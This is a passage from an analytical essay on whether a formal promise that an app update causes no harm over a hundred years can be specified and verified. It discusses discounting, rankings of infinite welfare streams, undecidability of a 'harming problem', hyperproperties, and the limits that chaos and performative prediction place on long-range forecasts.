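At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today has the same weight as about 145 deaths 500 years from now. At 3%, it has the same weight as about 2.6 million. But the 3% rate in this example is correct only for dollars. Being rich doesn't make a broken leg hurt less, and economic growth doesn't make a hen's pain easier to bear, so a specification written in terms of welfare can discount only by δ.

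Ramsey thought δ should be zero. *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020) quotes his 1928 remark that discounting later generations' welfare is "ethically indefensible" and comes from a weak imagination. Defenders of a positive δ reply that without it, people today might have to make enormous sacrifices for small gains to very many later generations. This serious worry could equally be a reason to limit how much morality can demand of anyone. With such a limit, we could still say that a death in 500 years is as bad as a death today.

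Uncertainty is a better reason to give distant harms less weight. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, there is about a 90% chance that it will still exist in 100 years and about a 61% chance in 500. Multiplying later human welfare by these probabilities gives the same kind of declining curve as δ, but it accounts for the chance that Lena will never exist, whereas δ gives her welfare less weight even if she does. In a specification, these probabilities belong in the world model, where new evidence can change them.

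Mixing the two leads to mistakes. A risk of human extinction is no reason to discount harm to fish that would survive us. And if the company doesn't know whether an effect in 2200 will be good or bad, a discount rate only makes the effect look small.

Uncertainty about the right discount rate makes the effective rate fall as losses become more distant. Suppose 1% and 3% are equally likely to be correct. The average weight of a loss 100 years away is then 0.21, which corresponds to a rate of about 1.6%. For a loss 500 years away, the average weight is 0.0035, which corresponds to about 1.1%. The effective rate approaches 1% because the 3% rate contributes almost nothing to the average for very distant losses.

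### Futures without end

The company's formula stops after 100 years. A promise about "the long run" may have no end date, in which case a specification has to compare endless sequences of welfare, with one number for each generation. Adding them up no longer works, because a sequence of ones and a sequence of twos both have an infinite total. Economists have asked whether some other ranking could still meet two modest requirements:

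- **Anonymity.** Swapping the welfare of two generations makes no difference. The economist Peter Diamond introduced this condition in 1965 to express equal treatment of generations.
- **Strong Pareto.** If at least one generation is better off and none is worse off, the sequence is better.

Diamond showed that no complete ranking can have both properties and also be continuous. Continuity roughly means that very small changes in welfare never cause a sudden jump in the ranking. In 1980, Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that complete rankings with both properties exist if they don't have to be continuous.

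Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra then showed in 2003 that no formula can express such a ranking by giving each sequence a numerical score. As *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) notes, this is true even if welfare has only two possible levels, say 0 and 1. The proof is short:

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1, and assign one to each generation.
2. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the sequence in which a generation has welfare 1 if its fraction is below r, and 0 otherwise. Let y(r) be the same sequence with one more generation raised from 0 to 1.
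3. By Strong Pareto, y(r) has a higher score than x(r), so there is a gap between their scores.
4. Take a larger number, s. Infinitely many generations have 1 in x(s) and 0 in x(r). By Anonymity, we can move the extra 1 in y(r) to one of these generations without changing the score. Strong Pareto then implies that x(s) has a higher score than y(r), so the gap for r lies entirely below the gap for s.
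5. Every gap contains a fraction, and no two gaps overlap. There would therefore have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers, and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are not.

Svensson's rankings still exist, but nobody can say what they are. The two requirements rank one sequence above another if, after a finite number of swaps between generations, it is at least as good for every generation and better for at least one. This leaves many pairs unranked, such as 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because no finite number of swaps makes either at least as good as the other for every generation. To complete the ranking, we would have to pick an unranked pair, decide which sequence is better, add everything that follows from that decision, and repeat this for uncountably many further pairs. We have no rule for deciding them all. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption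 in mathematics, guarantees that a complete set of decisions exists but doesn't specify one.

William Zame in 2007 and Luc Lauwers in 2010 showed that economists cannot find such a rule. A coin-tossing argument explains why. We toss a fair coin for each generation, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and compare the resulting sequence with its mirror image, in which every 1 becomes 0 and every 0 becomes 1. The argument concerns the probability that the ranking puts the sequence above its mirror image.

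Swapping generations doesn't change either sequence's place in the ranking, and by a theorem of probability, an event unaffected by such swaps has a chance of either 0 or 1. The original sequence and its mirror image are equally random, so each has the same chance of ranking higher. They can't both rank higher, so both chances are 0 and the two almost always tie. But if they tie and the original's first toss is changed from tails to heads, the original improves and its mirror image gets worse, which breaks the tie. Sequences that begin with heads are as common as those that begin with tails, so ties can't happen almost always. The ranking is therefore too irregular for these chances to exist.

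Mathematicians can't produce such an irregular set without the axiom of choice or something like it. Lauwers reached a similar conclusion using non-Ramsey sets. Such a set amounts to colouring every infinite set of whole numbers red or blue so that each contains infinite subsets of both colours. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) uses non-Ramsey sets to show that rankings based on some other ideas of fairness between generations can't be constructed either.

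A verifier can't check anything against a formal specification until someone writes it down. A company could write "the release must be at least as good as no release according to a complete ranking that satisfies Anonymity and Strong Pareto", but this doesn't specify which ranking. Even with a faster computer, no one could give an explicit definition and prove, from the usual axioms of mathematics, that it describes such a ranking.

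The company can avoid the problem by adding up welfare only to a finite horizon, which satisfies both requirements within that period. But this ignores all welfare after the horizon, and the choice of horizon can decide the result. For example, an update that adds one unit of welfare a year for a century and then takes away five units a year is a net gain over 100 years but a net loss over 121. Discounting welfare at a fixed positive rate also gives finite totals as long as welfare stays within limits, but it violates Anonymity.

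The company could also keep only the comparisons that the two requirements settle. These are easy to write down, but a verifier would often be unable to rank two outcomes. Another option is to weaken Strong Pareto. Requiring a higher score only when infinitely many generations gain isn't enough, because no numerical score satisfies both that condition and Anonymity. Basu and Mitra found a score that satisfies Anonymity if it only has to rise when every generation gains. For example, if welfare comes in whole numbers from zero upwards, each sequence can have the score of its worst-off generation. But the company could then make every other generation worse off without lowering the score, as long as none fell below the worst-off one.

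The most attractive option may be to leave welfare undiscounted and include the chance that the future ends in the world model. If that chance is the same every year and yearly welfare stays within limits, the expected total is finite, and every generation that exists counts equally. However, the total depends heavily on the estimate of that chance. With one unit of welfare a year, the expected total is about 1,000 if the yearly chance is 0.1%, and about 10,000 if it is 0.01%.

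## Whether a harm specification can be complete and whether compliance can be checked

Even if the app company settles on a baseline, a measure of welfare, a rule for comparing populations and a horizon, its formula might still miss some of what people mean by harm. And if it missed nothing, there might still be no way to check whether a given program satisfies it. These problems are independent. The rule "The app never sends a notification after ten at night" is easy to check but covers very little harm, while "The app never harms anyone" covers all harm, but only because it leaves the word undefined, so nobody could check it.

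Researchers have published proofs that no specification of harm can be complete and that no procedure can check every program for harm. The proof about checking is sound, though it proves less than some readers have thought. The proof about completeness has a serious gap.

### An argument from information theory

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that a specification can never contain all the information about harm. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits. If a notification is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, the entropy is one bit. If only one notification in ten is harmful, it is about 0.47 bits. Mutual information measures how much of the uncertainty about one thing disappears when we learn another. Let O be whether a case is really harmful, and S what the specification implies about it. Young's theorem is

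**I(O; S) < H(O)**

For example, suppose half of all notifications are harmful and the specification classifies 90% of them correctly, with errors equally common in both directions. The specification then supplies about 0.53 of the one bit needed. According to the theorem, no specification can supply the whole bit if harm is "external", meaning the specification doesn't determine what counts as harm. Young compares a specification to a map, which can't contain all the information about the territory.

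*Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) notes that the inequality holds for any two variables if < is replaced with ≤. The theorem therefore depends entirely on the inequality being strict. By a standard identity, also stated in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019), I(O; S) equals H(O) minus the uncertainty about O that remains once we know S. So the strict inequality means only that some uncertainty remains. Young begins the proof sketch by observing that O, being external, contains information not present in the specification. That is the same claim in different words, so the proof comes close to assuming its conclusion.

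Externality alone doesn't establish Young's claim. No specification determines whether a patient has died, but a rule that classifies an outcome as a death exactly when the patient has died leaves no uncertainty about deaths. Young would need to show that harm, unlike death, always includes something that a rule leaves out, which may be true but can't be shown with information theory.

A later summary of the work, Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), limits the theorem to cases where H(O) is above zero. The original needed this restriction, because if nothing is harmful, both sides of the inequality are zero. The summary also uses the data processing inequality, under which processing data can't add information about their source. If a company derives its specification from 10,000 examples of harmful notifications, the specification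 can't contain more information about harm than the examples do. This upper limit doesn't imply that the examples must leave something out, so the argument still depends on externality.

Young also proposes using the ratio I(O; S)/H(O) to measure how safe a system is. But a specification that classifies every harmful notification as harmless, and every harmless one as harmful, gets a perfect ratio of 1, because reversing its classifications gives the correct ones.

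### How long a specification would have to be

A better argument for a similar conclusion is based on the length of a specification. A document of k bits can't carry more than k bits of information about anything. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy use this fact in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) to derive a lower limit on how much information designers must give an AI system about their preferences.

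If a complete account of harm has to answer a million independent borderline questions, each equally likely to be answered yes or no until someone makes a judgement, the specification needs at least a million bits. That is only 125 kilobytes, less than most photographs take up, but answering the questions at one a minute for eight hours a day would take more than 2,000 working days. If there were infinitely many such questions, no finite specification could be complete. It's unclear whether harm raises infinitely many independent questions, since a few principles might settle many of them at once.

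The damage from an incomplete specification also depends on how the software uses it. Marklund and colleagues study agents that maximise a score for outcomes. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe if the score contains too little information about what its designers want. An agent that acts at random does not cause one; for example, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and stays on the floor. They also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can avoid catastrophe and still produce valuable results. So a gap in the company's definition of harm probably matters less if the app sends reminders on a fixed schedule than if it tries out millions of messages to find the ones that score best.

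### Vague cases, disagreement and drift

Although the theorem fails, Young is right that "harm" is ambiguous. Young measures the ambiguity with "semantic entropy", the entropy of a probability distribution over a word's possible meanings. If half of people use "harm" only for physical injury, a quarter also include distress, and a quarter also include financial loss, the semantic entropy is 1.5 bits. A company can reduce it to zero by stipulating one meaning, but its promise then won't cover everything that some users call harm.

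Stipulation also deals with vagueness. Most people would agree that losing one minute of sleep does no harm and that losing five hours does, but there may be no fact about where harm begins. If there isn't, a specification that sets the threshold at 30 minutes is arbitrary but can still be complete.

Uncertainty that comes from disagreement among judges is harder to remove. If a quarter of all notifications are harmless and every judge agrees on which ones, the entropy of the verdict is about 0.81 bits, and a good enough rule could eliminate all of it. If instead three-quarters of the judges consider each notification harmful and the rest consider it harmless, the entropy of a randomly chosen judge's verdict is also about 0.81 bits, but no rule based only on the notification can reduce it. Young suggests estimating H(O) from how much people disagree, which would conflate these two cases.

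Better information may not resolve such disagreements. In one of Young's examples, a medical triage system must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and treating one with severe injuries. Someone who wants to minimise total harm and someone who wants to minimise the worst individual harm could agree on every medical fact and still disagree about whom to treat, and a specification can adopt only one of their views.

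What counts as harm also changes over time. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this has happened to the related concept of safety. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 to describe how words connected with harm come to cover milder cases and new kinds of case. In the 1970s, "bullying" referred to intentional, repeated aggression by children against less powerful children. It now also covers adults shunning a colleague and acts that happen only once.

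Fearnley and Habli compare current discussions of AI with safety science, the engineering tradition behind many industrial standards. Safety science mainly covers damage to human health, property and the environment, where damage to health usually means bodily injury or severe psychological harm. Researchers and regulators now also discuss how chatbots and social media affect users' moods, and they have added new kinds of harm, such as biased hiring systems, the erosion of democratic institutions and the loss of control over advanced AI. Fearnley and Habli don't take a position on whether this expansion is progress overall.

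They give examples rather than counts of how people use the word, and not every example shows a change of meaning. An AI system that killed everyone would have been unsafe even under the oldest definition. More people now think it could happen. The attention to users' moods is better evidence of a change in meaning, since it seems to lower the threshold for harm.

Drift in the meaning of "harm" is a particular problem for a promise that lasts a hundred years. If the company fixes the meaning on the day of release, the promise may permit things that everybody regards as harmful in 2080. Young gives the example of a robot that obeys all its rules but causes psychological harm, which its makers can reply was never mentioned in the specification. The company could instead define harm as whatever people at the time consider harmful, but then nobody would know at release what the promise requires.

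### The harming problem

Even a perfect definition of harm wouldn't guarantee that anyone could check programs against it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) calls this task "the harming problem". Solving it would require a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always correctly determines whether running any program R on any input D will harm humans.

Their proof that no such procedure exists relies on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this for every program and input. If one could, we could write a program that applies the algorithm to the program's own code, runs forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong. The proof about harm takes five steps:

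1. Assume that Harm(R, D) exists.
2. Choose any program P and any input x.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs P on x without any connection to the outside world. If P stops, HaltHarm then executes a routine that harms someone.
4. HaltHarm harms someone if and only if P stops on x.
5. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether P stops on x. Since P and x could be anything, this would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

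The proof requires only that some harmful routine exists. If the routine printed the letter Q instead, the same steps would show that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever print a Q. The result therefore comes from the variety of possible programs and has little to do with how complicated harm is.

Alfonseca and colleagues also connect the harming problem to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. They write that any non-trivial property of a program is undecidable, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have it and others don't. This is too broad, because some non-trivial properties are easy to decide. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend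 on what a program computes, not on how it is written. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) adds that anyone who applies the theorem must first show that the property in question is of this kind. Harm may not be, since two apps could produce the same outputs while one uses a thousand times as much electricity. However, the argument Alfonseca and colleagues make with HaltHarm doesn't need Rice's theorem.

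The harming problem is also lopsided, because running a program for long enough will show if it does something forbidden, but may never show that it doesn't. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates this with a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproven, is true. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so testing the program on numbers in that range would find nothing wrong, but certifying it as safe would require a proof of the conjecture.

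### Programs written to be checked

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the theorem but points out that it concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no algorithm can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Programmers can also write code that is easier to verify.

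Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, which would make its behaviour as hard to predict as that of programs in general. CSER replies that engineers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves observe that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events leading to nuclear war, and that people use their phones anyway.

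CSER's reply seems right to me, and it applies even more clearly to an ordinary app, whose developers have no reason to include anything like HaltHarm. It is less reassuring for an app store, which has to judge programs by strangers, some of whom want to get harmful code past the reviewers. Pérez-Acle's simulations also suggest that the difficulty comes mainly from programs designed to cause it. Of 2.2 million randomly generated short programs, only 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught all the unsafe ones that the simulation could classify. These percentages don't carry over to real apps, which are not random strings of instructions.

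A checker can also avoid the theorem by leaving some programs undecided. It could, for instance, approve an app only if its code has no way of sending notifications. It would then never approve an app that sends one at midnight, but it would reject many harmless apps. Pérez-Acle proves that every reliable checker fails to certify some safe program. One such program searches for a certificate of its own safety from the checker and does something forbidden only if it finds one. A reliable checker never certifies this program, so the program never does anything forbidden and is therefore safe.

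*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems only from parts that engineers have already verified and that always stop. For example, a standard neural network always stops because each layer performs a fixed number of operations. If the input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and one could in principle check the output for each. A system with loops, such as an AI agent that keeps feeding its outputs back into itself, may never stop, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces it to.

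They assume that someone supplies a "judge function", which determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. They also suggest running it while the system is in use and replacing any unacceptable output with a harmless one, which avoids checking all the inputs in advance. This works if the judge function is simple, for example if it only requires a number to be between 0 and 1. For the app company, the function would have to solve the whole original problem of determining whether a notification will leave any living being worse off within a hundred years.

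Harmlessness also doesn't carry over from parts to wholes the way stopping does. A feature that shows a user's location to her friends may be harmless, and so may a feature that lets strangers add her as a friend, but an app with both could help a stalker find her.

Gumbau Mezquita raises a different objection to Melo and colleagues, based on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. An algorithm can decide whether any one finite system is safe, but no algorithm can confirm every statement that is true of all finite systems. This matters for software that can rewrite itself without limit, because a certificate for today's version doesn't cover all the versions that might follow. It matters much less for a company that releases one fixed version at a time and can check each one first.

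### Safety, liveness and deadlines

Whether anyone can check a requirement also depends on its form. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property here means a requirement that something bad never happens. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) explains that the bad thing must be detectable in finite time and impossible for later events to undo. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, so a run that begins badly could still go on to satisfy it. The zoo's turnstile had to meet a safety property, "entries never exceed payments", and a liveness property, "anyone who has paid eventually gets in".

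| Requirement for the app | Kind | Can a finite record show a violation? | Can a finite record show compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never sends a notification after ten at night | Safety | Yes | No |
| Every support request eventually gets an answer | Liveness | No | No |
| Every support request gets an answer within 24 hours | Safety | Yes | No |
| It sends no notification after ten at night in its first year | Safety with a finite horizon | Yes | Yes, after a year |

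Adding a deadline turns the second requirement into the third, so a company that wants others to be able to hold it to a promise should include one. The last column concerns records of what the app has done. A proof about the code can sometimes show compliance sooner, for example if every notification passes through a function that checks the clock. But Pérez-Acle's results imply that no method can provide such a proof for every compliant program.

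Pérez-Acle shows that evidence can confirm a requirement about visible behaviour only if some finite record would establish that the requirement is met, whatever happens later. He therefore advises people who write rules to base compliance on something the program visibly does. One such requirement is "The app asks for the user's consent before it sends its first notification", because once the app has asked, no later event can change that.

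The company's formula is similar to a safety property because it applies to every moment separately. If a user is worse off on Tuesday than she would have been, nothing that happens on Wednesday can undo the violation. Under the counterfactual comparative account, a later gain can make up for the loss, so we can't establish a violation until her life is over. If the company promises only that the world will be no worse "in the long run" and sets no end date, no finite record could show that it has broken the promise.

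### Why harm is a hyperproperty

The formula still differs from an ordinary safety property because it compares two histories, and neither violates it alone. We can tell from a record of what the app did that it sent a notification after ten, but we can't tell from a record of how long Ana slept that the update made her sleep less.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined the term "hyperproperties" for requirements that involve more than one run of a system. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) explains that an ordinary property is the set of runs that satisfy it. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, because whether a system satisfies it depends on how the system's runs relate to one another.

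The standard example is confidentiality. A program keeps a password secret if its public output would be the same whatever the password was. Showing a violation requires two runs with different passwords and different outputs. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) describes self-composition, a way of reducing such requirements to ordinary safety properties. The verifier combines two copies of the program into one and checks that their public outputs never differ.

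The same technique would work for the structural causal model of Ana's sleep, though the result would be only as reliable as the model. The verifier would combine two copies of the model with the same background facts, let the app send a late notification in only one, and check that she never sleeps worse in that copy than in the other. *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (2022) constructs its alternative runs using Halpern and Judea Pearl's approach to causation, which allows some variables to keep their actual values, as in the case of Batman's heart attack.

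If chance affects Ana's sleep, the company must also decide which histories to compare. Requiring every possible history with the update to be at least as good as every possible history without it is too strict, because even a harmless update would fail when bad luck with it is worse than good luck without it. A weaker requirement is that every possible history with the update be at least as good as some possible history without it. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) presents an automated method for checking requirements of this form. However, this requirement is far too lenient. If the update raised Ana's risk of insomnia from one in a million to one in two, the requirement would still hold, because insomnia was already possible without the update. The company would do better to compare probabilities, or to pair histories in which the same chance events occur.

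Timing causes another difficulty. Pérez-Acle's simulations included programs that published the same endless sequence of numbers whatever the secret was, but at speeds that depended on the secret. These programs complied with his version of confidentiality, which ignores timing. A test that stopped both runs after a fixed number of steps wrongly rejected them, and longer tests didn't help. The company's formula has a similar fault. If the update leads Ana to take the same holiday in July instead of June, she may be worse off in June than she would have been without it, and this counts as a violation under the formula.

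### A hundred years is finite but too long to compute

The halting problem arises because a program can run forever, so a finite horizon removes it. If the world model is also finite, a verifier can in principle compare every possible history with the corresponding history without the update. The company's formula stops after a hundred years, so it is decidable with a finite model.

If the only uncertainty is whether Ana opens the app's daily notification, there are 2³⁰ possible histories over 30 days, or about a billion, and a computer could check them all. Over a year, there are about 7.5 × 10¹⁰⁹, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Over a hundred years, the number of histories has 10,988 digits.

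The verifier can avoid listing every history if Ana's past affects her future only through how much sleep she has missed. We could record that in whole hours from 0 to 10, and the verifier could then merge all the histories that leave her in the same state. With 11 states and two possible responses a day, it would need about 800,000 steps for the whole century, which would take a laptop less than a second. If a billion users lived entirely separate lives, a data centre could still check each of them.

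But users affect one another. They share posts, drive on the same roads and have children together. Even if each of a billion users could be in only two states, there would be 2 to the power of one billion possible combinations, a number with about 301 million digits. This count leaves out hens and the second history that each comparison needs. The verifier could make the calculation manageable by treating users as interchangeable and recording only how many are in each state, but it would then lose track of who knows whom, which helps determine who gets hurt.

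No shortcut works for every program, though a cleverer method might exploit some other regularity in the model. Pérez-Acle proves this limit with a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the time limit is T steps, a checker that is always right must spend roughly T steps on some programs of this kind, so in the worst case it is no faster than running the program. The finite memory of real computers does not help much, because a machine with m bits of memory can be in 2ᵐ states, and a checker that is always right needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps in the worst case.

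Other decidable problems also take a lot of computation, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects several examples. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case. For one type of transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory required grows exponentially in the worst case. Particular networks can be much easier to verify. But these results concern only the software, whereas the app company would have to verify the software together with a model of everyone it affects.

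The company could instead run a random sample of histories, which would take little computation. The results might support a promise about average effects, but they wouldn't show that the formula holds, because a single loss in a history outside the sample would violate it.

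## Why predictions of long-run effects lose accuracy

A verifier's result is only as reliable as its world model's predictions, and the app company's promise requires predictions a hundred years ahead. Over that time, small errors in the starting data grow, people change their behaviour in response to the software, and events happen that the model doesn't include.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

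In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The weather is the standard example. If a forecast starts with an error of δ, the error after time t is about δe^(λt), where λ is a growth rate called the Lyapunov exponent. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error we can tolerate. Solving for the time at which this happens gives the prediction horizon:

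**t = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)**

Because δ is inside a logarithm, dividing it by a given number adds only a fixed amount to the horizon. As Brisch and Kantz (2019) explain in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, dividing the initial error by e (about 2.7) adds 1/λ, the Lyapunov time. According to *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025), the conventional limit for meaningful prediction is two or three Lyapunov times.

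In 1966, the meteorologist Jule Charney and his colleagues reported that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, instruments twice as accurate would extend forecasts by five days, and instruments a thousand times as accurate would extend them by 50. A forecast of the weather a hundred years from now would require an initial error about 10²¹⁹⁹ times smaller than the error we could tolerate in the forecast. For comparison, the observable universe is about 10⁴² times as wide as a proton.

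*Predictability*, a review of the mathematics of chaos, calls the formula "too naive" for realistic systems. The Lyapunov exponent is an average, so errors grow faster than the formula predicts at some times and slower at others. The exponent also describes infinitely small errors, whereas real errors have a finite size. Size matters in the atmosphere because small structures change fastest. A cloud changes within minutes or hours, while an area of high pressure lasts for days. With better instruments, the remaining errors are therefore small but grow very quickly.

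Brisch and Kantz propose that an error of size E grows at a relative rate of aE^(−β), which increases without limit as E shrinks. The horizon is then (Δ^β − δ^β)/(aβ), and even perfect instruments could not extend it beyond Δ^β/(aβ). They fitted this to data from an American weather model and got a = 0.1 and β = 0.63, with time in days and errors as a share of the largest possible error. In the table, which compares the two formulas, a forecast counts as useless only when its error reaches that maximum.

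| Initial error, as a share of the maximum | Horizon if errors double every five days | Horizon in Brisch and Kantz's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 days | 12.2 days |
| 1% | 33 days | 15.0 days |
| 0.1% | 50 days | 15.7 days |
| Approaching zero | No limit | 15.9 days |

The exact limit is uncertain because the data came from a single weather model and Brisch and Kantz read them off another team's published graph. Researchers using a European model also estimated a limit of about 15 days.

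Recent work with machine-learning models suggests that the limit may be further away. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) searched for the starting conditions that would have given the weather model GraphCast its best forecasts for dates throughout 2020. The adjusted conditions reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and the longest runs kept some skill for 33 days. But the search used records of the weather that followed, and nobody knows whether a forecaster could find such conditions in advance. When Vonich and Hakim put the same conditions into a different model, the error fell by only 21%, so much of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's faults. Even if forecasters could match the result without hindsight, they would gain only a few weeks.

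Over long periods, even a stable AI weather model produces plausible weather for the time of year rather than a forecast for a particular day. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran nine AI weather models for two simulated years. In five of them, at least one variable eventually grew without limit, in one case after about eight days. The output of a sixth stopped matching the seasons. Two models, Aurora and SFNO, kept producing realistic weather with the right seasons. But when Aurora was given the weather of 1 January and a date of 1 June, its output came to resemble June within days.

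Plausible weather is still useful, because anyone can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January without predicting the temperature on 9 July. Similarly, the app company might be able to predict the update's effect on average sleep long after it can no longer predict the effect on Ana's. But the formula concerns each being separately, and chaos probably makes it false for any update. An update changes where some people drive and how much heat their phones give off. These disturbances grow until the weather differs from what it would have been without the update. Some storm then kills a deer that would otherwise have lived, and another deer survives that would otherwise have died, though no one could find out which deer they were.

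### People react to software and to forecasts

Unlike storms, people can change what they do in response to a forecast. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting is impossible because an authoritative forecast changes the economic activity it describes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of later work, gives two everyday examples. If a video service predicts that you will like a video and displays it prominently, you are more likely to watch it, which helps make the prediction true. If a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

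A public forecast can be accurate even when people react to it, so Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. Suppose the company announces what share of its users will sleep badly next month, and the announcement makes users more careful. If it announces a share of p, the actual share is 0.4 − 0.5p. Announcing 40% therefore leads to only 20% sleeping badly, while announcing 26.7% leads to 26.7%. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that at least one accurate forecast always exists if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast.

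The company still has to find that forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which brought the subject into machine learning, studies what happens when a developer repeatedly retrains a model on data that its last version helped produce. In the example, this means announcing each month whatever happened the month before. The announcements go 40%, 20%, 30%, 25%, 27.5%, and settle at 26.7%. But if users react three times as strongly, so that the actual share is 0.9 − 1.5p, the announcements go 40%, 30%, 45%, 22.5%, 56%, 6%, and end up alternating between 0% and 90%. An announcement of 36% would have come true, but retraining never reaches it. If a small change in the forecast can cause a sudden change in the response, there may be no correct forecast at all. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one-half and 0 whenever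 it is above.

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. They proved that repeated retraining converges if D(θ) changes slowly enough as θ changes and the measure of error is well behaved. But a company that hasn't released its update yet has data only from the version people already use, so it doesn't know how strongly users will react to the new one. The framework also assumes that a given model produces the same distribution whenever a developer deploys it. That may be reasonable for a few months, but an app released in 2026 will have very different users in 2076, partly because the app will have changed them.

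Accuracy also becomes a poor guide to whether a forecast is good for anyone. In a simple example, an app has two equally large groups of users. If it tells everyone that the chance of a bad night is 50%, the actual chance is 70% in one group and 30% in the other. Raising or lowering the forecast moves the actual chance in the same direction by a fifth as much. The honest forecast for the first group is then 75%, because giving that forecast makes the actual chance 75%. But a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error, a standard measure of accuracy. The actual chance is then only 77%, but the outcome is less random. These figures follow from a coin-tossing example in the paper by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who call this "steering", as opposed to learning. A company that rewards accuracy alone could end up with an app that gives bad sleepers worse nights because those nights are easier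 to predict.

Forecasts can also be calibrated but uninformative. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events given a 30% chance actually happen. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however people react to them, but that these forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose users told they have a 50% chance of sleeping badly do so half the time, those told 100% always do, and those told 0% never do. Telling everyone 50% is calibrated, but it doesn't help tell apart the users who will sleep badly from those who won't. It is also much worse for users than telling everyone 0%, which would be equally calibrated and always come true.

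*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes one way to avoid the feedback by asking for forecasts conditional on each action someone might take in response. The company could ask how users will sleep if it releases the update and if it doesn't. This works when a forecast affects the outcome only through the company's decision, but not if the forecast becomes public and worries users. Since the company will do only one of the two things, nobody will learn whether the other forecast was right.

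### Events that no model lists

A model gives probabilities only to events it can describe. In 1990, someone modelling the effects of mobile phones could have included car accidents and radiation, but probably not teenagers comparing themselves with strangers in edited photographs. The obvious remedy is to add an event called "something else" with a probability of, say, 5%.

To include that event in a calculation, we would also need to know how much it changes welfare under each of the company's choices. Suppose the update brings a gain of two units of welfare in all the cases the model describes. If "something else" could mean anything from a loss of 1,000 units to a gain of 1,000, it contributes between −50 and +50 to the expected value, so we can no longer tell from the model whether the update does more good than harm. A narrow enough range would solve this, but no one can justify a range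 for the effects of an event that no one has described.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a statistical method for estimating how often new kinds of event occur. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a company has received 1,000 complaints, and 20 of them are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next complaint is of a new kind is about 2%. This assumes that the next complaint comes from the same source as the others, but a new software release changes the source. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the new problem will be.

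Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on data are often confidently wrong in new situations. They suggest spreading belief over many theories of how the world works and updating as evidence arrives. They are hopeful about approximate methods, although exact ones take too much computation. This approach would help the company avoid overconfidence in one theory, but it wouldn't help with an event that every theory under consideration leaves out.

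### A guarantee over 36,500 days

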